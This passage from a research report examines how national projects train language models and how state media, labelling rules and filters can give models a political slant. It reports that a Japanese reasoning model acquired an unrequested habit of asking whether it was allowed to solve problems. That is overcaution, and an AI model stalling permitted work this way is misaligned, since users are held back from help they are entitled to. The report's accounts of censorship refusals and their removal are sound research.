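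Local training can also weaken a model. When Dobler and colleagues trained finished Qwen3 models on Swahili or Telugu, the models became much worse at unfamiliar tasks with English content. On hard mathematics, Qwen3 8B lost an average of 14 points in the language of its training and 18 in others. Training on English questions avoided most of this damage. A country that runs its own reinforcement learning should include some English problems in the training and test the model on hard problems.

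The team ran each setting once and left out the KL penalty that might have limited the losses. The tasks were puzzles generated from templates, not questions from real users.

Other studies also found that reinforcement learning carries over well between languages. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) found that it carries over better than supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) found the same for translating languages absent from the training. In *Incentivizing Parametric Knowledge via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), training models to translate names into five Asian and Semitic languages also improved their results in five European and Turkic languages by 7.27 per cent.

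### A Japanese model and a Swahili one

National projects can skip reinforcement learning, as AI Singapore did with its Qwen-based SEA-LION 4.5. Any reinforcement learning behind that model was done elsewhere. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) describes CAT-Thinking, a model that reasons in Japanese, for which the Tokyo company CyberAgent did its own reinforcement learning. CAT-Thinking builds on a version of Swallow that started as Qwen3 8B.

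Training had three steps:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics and code, with the reasoning translated into Japanese.
2. GRPO with partial credit for the right format, Japanese reasoning and a correct answer.
3. GRPO with a strict reward that required both a correct answer and the exact format.

Without the initial training on Japanese text, every answer in a group often earned the same reward, so GRPO had no better answers to reinforce. With it, the model reasoned in Japanese on every test within a few hundred steps of GRPO. GRPO failed when applied to the original Qwen3 8B without that initial training. After 15,000 steps, Japanese appeared in only 6 of 192 samples of its reasoning, and only where the question asked for it.

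CAT-Thinking kept up with the English-reasoning models on most English tests, but fell behind on Japanese versions of science and mathematics tests. It also lost some of Swallow's social judgement:

| Test (per cent correct) | Qwen3 8B | Swallow | CAT-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday morality, written in Japan | 70.8 | 88.3 | 86.7 |
| Everyday morality, translated from English | 72.9 | 75.9 | 72.2 |
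| Jubaku (cultural bias) | 92.9 | 97.9 | 85.8 |

Jinnai suspects that the training contained too much mathematics and code and too little about social situations. That is plausible, because scores fell on the translated questions as well as the Japanese ones. Reasoning in Japanese did not make the model's judgements more Japanese. The training also produced an odd habit that none of the rewards was designed to encourage. In 85 per cent of cases, the model began by asking whether it was allowed to solve the problem.

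The Swahili model is for pupils who need to follow the working as well as see the answer. Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues trained it on about 2,300 translated school problems in *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026). Badly formatted answers earned no reward. Others earned 0.5 for the correct number and up to 0.25 for how closely the Swahili explanation matched a reference text. The table gives accuracy on 250 human-translated problems.

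| Starting model | Before | GRPO only | Fine-tuning, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 40.8 | 51.2 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 52.8 | 53.6 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32.0 | 68.8 | 70.8 |

The best result, 79.2 per cent, came from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 that other developers had further pretrained on African languages. The ordinary Qwen3 of that size scored 13.6 points lower, so here too local text made the later training more effective.

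GPT-4o scored 68.0 per cent under the same rules, partly because it wrote dollar signs that the checking program rejected. But two native speakers who compared explanations without knowing their origin preferred GPT-4o's overall. The sample was small, and both speakers had co-written the study. Even so, an explanation can clearly be good without closely matching the characters of a reference text.

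### What still needs local people

The evidence is much stronger for some abilities than for others:

| Ability | Does it carry over from other languages? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Mostly, but less to Swahili and Telugu | Strong for checkable tasks |
| General quality of answers | Yes, and better from several languages than from English alone | Moderate, as models did most of the judging |
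| Format | Probably | Moderate, mostly indirect |
| Refusing widely recognised harms | Probably | Moderate |
| Refusing local harms | Partly | Weak, mainly one study |
| Tone and politeness | Unknown | Very weak |

Where format doesn't carry over, a project can fix it with little computing and no labellers. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), verifiable rewards cut format failures from 24 to 2.5 per cent and stray text in another language from 3.5 per cent to none. Each training run took the equivalent of about 78 hours on a single chip.

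Borrowed reward models can at least detect some unnatural writing. When Dang's team paired answers translated from English with answers written directly in the target language, the reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91 per cent of the time. However, the two answers came from different models, so differences in quality may explain part of this result.

Other results suggest that general labels are not enough. In the CARE tests on Chinese culture, native speakers' labels usually worked better than HelpSteer3's, but the test questions mostly covered knowledge. None of these experiments measured whether a model trained on foreign preferences chooses the polite *aap* over the familiar *tum* when it writes to a stranger in Hindi.

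Before paying for thousands of labels, a project could write a few hundred pairs of answers that differ only in politeness and check which answer in each pair a reward model trained on another language scores higher. If its scores usually match native speakers' preferences, the money would be better spent on local text or on requests that reveal local harms.

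## Can national data and labelling rules give a model a political slant?

State-controlled text can give a model a political slant. Further training on Chinese state media made a model describe China's government more favourably, and American chatbots have answered questions about that government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Labelling rules could slant a model's answers even more on the topics they cover. China has detailed labelling rules, and Chinese models refuse far more political questions than American ones, but it is hard to tell how much of that difference comes from the labels.

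A slant here means a tendency to portray a government, party or person more favourably than another model does, or than the same model does in another language. The definition is comparative because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

### Text, labels and filters

Pretraining text can create a slant through what it contains, such as copies of official news, and through what it lacks, such as reports of protests. Labellers can create one by following instructions to prefer certain answers. The company that runs the finished service can add filters that block some questions, or hidden instructions that tell the model what to say. Each of these should leave different traces:

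| Source of the slant | Likely trace | Best test |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A different tone in the country's language, even in foreign models | Train identical models with and without the text |
| Labels | Refusals or set positions on the topics in the rules, in several languages | Compare the model before and after fine-tuning |
| Filters and hidden instructions | Stock replies, or answers that change overnight | Run the downloaded weights without the company's service |

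Different causes of slant can produce similar behaviour. Labels written only in Chinese could produce a slant that appears only in Chinese, and fine-tuning can teach a model to give the same stock reply as a filter. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change one thing at a time.

### State media in the training text

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training collection derived from Common Crawl, for long stretches of wording that also appear in two collections of Chinese news. One collection has 530,694 newspaper articles that follow scripts from the central government. The other has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of President Xi Jinping.

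They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Official wording was more common in text about politics. Between 3 and 24 per cent of documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions matched. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of the copies.

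A match shows that a page shares wording with a state text, but it doesn't show who wrote the page. A page that quotes an official statement to criticise it could also match. But the two collections cover only part of what the Chinese state writes or edits, so the true share of state-influenced text is probably higher.

Companies don't publish their training text, so the team tested whether commercial models had memorised such wording. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as many as for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. Messing, a co-author, reports that newer models complete substantially more of them. This is good evidence that the training text included state media, but a model can memorise a slogan without giving answers that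 support it.

To test the effect on answers, Waight's team continued pretraining the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on three kinds of Chinese text: the scripted articles, other state-controlled news about the same topics and dates, and random pages from CulturaX. Each resulting version then received the same kind of English fine-tuning. The team asked the models 144 questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and compared their answers with those of the starting model.

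After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 per cent of the time. All three kinds of text had some effect, but the scripted articles had the strongest. Since the other news covered the same events, the way the scripts describe those events probably matters, not just their subject or language. After 64,000 documents, the model trained on random pages still called China an autocratic state, while the one trained on scripted articles called it a democratic country.

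The effect also appeared in languages that share characters with simplified Chinese, most strongly in traditional Chinese, then Japanese and Korean. English answers changed as well.

The 80 per cent figure measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much. The articles were added late in training, with no other text mixed in, to a model that had been trained on little Chinese. In ordinary pretraining they would be a tiny part of the data, so the experiment can't show how strongly they affect GPT or Claude. It is closer to how a national project adapts a foreign model. A government that continued Llama's pretraining on its own state news archive would be doing almost the same thing, whether or not it wanted a slant.

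### American models in other countries' languages

China's government does not instruct OpenAI's labellers, so a pro-government slant in OpenAI's Chinese answers is more likely to come from the training text. In a blind comparison of GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to questions about Chinese politics, nine research assistants judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions that were not about China, the figure was around 50 per cent.

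The team then compared more models, using a language model as the judge. The larger model from each company showed the wider gap: 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus against 68.8 for Claude Sonnet, and 84.0 for GPT-4o against 72.6 for GPT-3.5. Questions from real users about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party gave similar results.

Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. This counts against the idea that models are simply more polite about every government in Chinese. But state media may not have caused the whole gap, because Chinese people writing in their own words may also think better of their government than foreigners do, and English text may be slanted against it.

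Waight and colleagues then looked at 37 other countries, each home to over 70 per cent of the speakers of its language. They asked four American models about each country's government and institutions, in the local language and in English, with about 134 prompts per country. The models tended to be more favourable in the local language where the press was less free. In countries with a free press, answers in the two languages differed little, or the local-language answers were slightly less favourable. The team links these less favourable answers to earlier research suggesting that competition between newspapers encourages negative news.

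The pattern remained when the team used Chinese or Spanish instead of English as the comparison language, so an English slant alone cannot explain it. But countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways. Turkmenistan, for instance, also has little text online, and a model that writes poor Turkmen might fall back on bland praise. The language model that judged the answers could also misjudge them. The comparison fits the Chinese experiment well but would be weak evidence on its own.

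*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state media articles, found that state media supplied up to 17.8 per cent of all web text in some low-resource languages, with the highest share in Uyghur. It also found that a chatbot's answers differed more between languages when the chatbot searched state media aimed at foreign readers. State media can therefore affect an answer even when a developer has kept it out of the training text.

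### What the text leaves out

Censorship also removes text that a model might have learnt from. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, point out that reports of protests and other collective action are largely absent from the Chinese text available for training. A model may still learn about these events from English text, but its training data will contain few Chinese descriptions of them.

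Some developers remove state-influenced text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers filter Russian text with particular care. They cite a Latvian regulator's restrictions on sites linked to Russian state media. They also filter by topic because, they say, Russian law punishes people who publicly disagree with the state on subjects such as gay rights, so what remains online doesn't show the range of Russian opinion.

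That is a reasonable argument, but filtering is a political choice too. A topic filter could discard pages by Russians who oppose the war in Ukraine along with pages that justify it. A list of blocked sites is more precise, but the CulturaX search suggests it could miss most copies of official text on other sites.

### What China tells its labellers

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. According to Pan and Xu, the measures require services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A service that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before release. In 2024, 238 services completed this process.

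China has more detailed standards for data labelling, which it also subsidises. They distinguish functional labels, which teach a model to do tasks, from safety labels, which teach it to avoid risky answers. The State Administration for Market Regulation's draft *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024) proposed that safety labels make up at least 30 per cent of fine-tuning labels. It also gave preference to Chinese-made labelling platforms.

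The final version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It recommends a share of only 3 per cent for safety labels and drops the preference for Chinese platforms. But it also recommends at least 200 safety labels for each of 31 risks, or 6,200 in all, which would be 12 per cent of a set of 50,000 labels.

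The final standard controls the labellers' work closely:

- Labellers must pass an exam on the law, the labelling rules and how to recognise risks, and can lose their permission to work if they fail a later one.
- The person who writes a label can't also review it.
- At least one reviewer must approve every safety label, while functional labels need only spot checks.
- When labellers disagree, an arbitrator decides which label to keep.
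- If more than 5 per cent of a batch's safety labels fail the check, the company must discard the batch.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a companion standard for finished services, lists the risks. The first eight are classed as violations of socialist core values. They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image, but also promoting terrorism and pornography. Most of the other 23 concern discrimination, business offences such as copyright infringement, and personal rights such as privacy, which Western companies' safety rules might also cover.

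Labellers must answer risky questions in a way that avoids the risk and guides the user in a positive direction. The examples in the labelling standard concern pirated software and perpetual-motion machines, and none shows how to answer a question about a banned protest. The political content of the labels therefore depends on each company's own instructions.

Preference labels in PRISM and Community Alignment record what a person liked, but a safety label made under these rules records whether the person applied them correctly. A Chinese labeller who disagrees with the government has no way to express that disagreement.

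They also remove the disagreement that would otherwise limit a label's effect. Suppose 95 per cent of the labels on a topic prefer the approved answer and 5 per cent prefer another. The reward model then learns to score the approved answer higher by ln(95/5), or 2.94. Suppose also that the starting model gave that answer 10 per cent of the time. Under the same simplified calculation as in the earlier examples, reinforcement learning with β = 0.5 would raise this to about 98 per cent. This suggests that a few thousand consistent labels could change a model's answers on the topics they cover without changing most of its other answers.

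### Test questions and keyword lists

The service standard also describes how to test a finished model:

| Test | Minimum number of questions | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Are the answers free of all 31 risks? | 2,000 | At least 90 per cent |
| Does the model refuse what it should? | 500 | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Does it answer what it should? | 500 | At most 5 per cent refused |

Testers can draw a random sample from each set. The questions must cover every language the service supports, and companies have to update them at least once a month.

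In the last test, the questions a model must answer include some about China's political system, history, image and heroic martyrs, so a general-purpose chatbot can't pass by refusing to discuss politics at all. It has to answer many of these questions without harming the national image, which encourages favourable answers as well as refusals.

However, a pass may be weak evidence of how the model handles other questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky test questions to improve the model and then testing it again, so a developer could end up training the model on the questions used to test it.

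The standard also requires companies to reject any source of text in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". They must screen users' questions with keywords, classification models or similar tools, and suspend people who repeatedly enter banned content. The standard recommends a keyword list of at least 10,000 entries, updated weekly.

CSET, the American research centre that published the English translation, is unsure how far China can enforce the stricter measures when its AI companies compete so fiercely. Where companies comply, they apply political rules to text, labels and filters at once, and outsiders see only the combined result.

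### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events censored on social media. The models date from 2023 and 2025.

In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36, Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10. None of the American models refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. The Chinese models' answers also tended to be shorter, even excluding refusals.

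The difference in accuracy was smaller. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 8.3 per cent for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. BaiChuan's figure is less reassuring because the model refused most questions and so had fewer chances to get one wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist, which could be evasion or ignorance.

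All the models tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if Chinese training text contributed to the refusals. But language mattered much less than the model's country of origin. On 30 less sensitive topics, the Chinese models refused much less often and were closer to the American ones. So the gap between them probably comes from companies complying with the rules, since neither poor technology nor general caution explains it.

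ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only one of the four Chinese models released before the Interim Measures took effect. This is also consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM is a single model with academic origins, and Pan and Xu say their study doesn't prove causation.

Even if regulation did cause the refusals, the audit cannot show how, because a model trained to refuse and a filter that replaces the model's answer can produce the same sentence. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so an auditor could run the model outside the company's service, without any filter applied there. If the model still refused, training alone could explain the refusal. The cause would most likely be fine-tuning, because ordinary web pages rarely contain an AI assistant's apology for not answering.

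### Russian, Gulf and Western models

*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison, covering 19 models from American, European, Israeli, Chinese, Russian and Gulf organisations. Each model described 3,991 politically relevant people in whichever of the UN's six official languages it supported. In a new conversation, the same model rated how positive each description was on a five-point scale. This method is closer to ordinary use than a survey of the model's values, because the first request doesn't ask for an opinion.

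The team gave each person tags from a set of 61, such as support for the European Union, and compared the average ratings for each tag. The main pattern, which explained 54.7 per cent of the variation, ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Two Gulf models, Jais from the United Arab Emirates and Silma from Saudi Arabia, were at the far conservative end. Chinese models answering in Chinese rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more highly than American models did in English. The American models rated Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more highly.

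The three Russian models also differed from the Western ones, but this difference is harder to interpret. They were tested only in Russian and English, while several Western models answered in all six languages, so the regional averages partly reflect the languages used. The two Gulf models, which answered only in Arabic and English, have the same problem.

Other weaknesses affect the whole study. A model's rating depends on both how it wrote a text and how it judged that text. GPT-4 assigned the tags, and the team did not check them systematically. Western politicians are overrepresented, partly because everyone on the list needed a Wikipedia summary in all six languages. Buyl and colleagues questioned the models in November and December 2024. They did not try to identify what caused the differences.

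Language cannot explain the differences between American models answering in English. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with equality, inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Both companies presumably trained on much of the same English web, so their selection of text, their labels or their instructions to the model probably contributed. Alibaba's and Baidu's models similarly differed from each other in Chinese, with Baidu's closer to official Chinese positions, so companies under the same national rules evidently still have some freedom.

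Some direct evidence about the later stages comes from Western models. Ryan and colleagues found a shift towards American opinion after pretraining, though mostly in models trained without human preference labels. Changes at deployment matter too. Waight and colleagues note that xAI admitted a change to Grok's response software had steered it towards a particular political topic. Western companies made these decisions themselves, whereas Chinese companies answer to a regulator, but users might find either kind of slant equally hard to notice.

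### Can further training remove a slant?

Refusals are probably easier to remove than a slant in how a model describes the world. The weaker safeguards of the Thai and Nordic models adapted from Llama suggest that later training can undo refusals even when nobody intends it. In 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on topics censored in China.

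Retraining a model on one set of censored topics and testing it on another would show whether it lacks the facts or was only taught not to mention them. If it gives accurate answers about events that its new examples did not cover, it must have learnt the facts in pretraining. If it answers just as confidently but invents the details, the facts were probably missing from its pretraining text, and making it more willing to answer would make it worse.

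A change in tone is harder to interpret. Waight and colleagues note that a company could make its Chinese and English answers agree through extensive fine-tuning, or by translating questions without telling users, and still not remove the influence of state media. So if new labels hid a slant, that would not show that old labels had caused it. They also cite work suggesting that developers can't easily remove one influence from a trained model without damaging its quality.

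Developers can find the cause much more easily than outside auditors because they can keep a copy of the model after each stage of training. DeepSeek could put Pan and Xu's 145 questions to its model after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and again in the public service, to see where the refusals begin. To trace a change in tone to particular documents, it would still have to train a second model without them.
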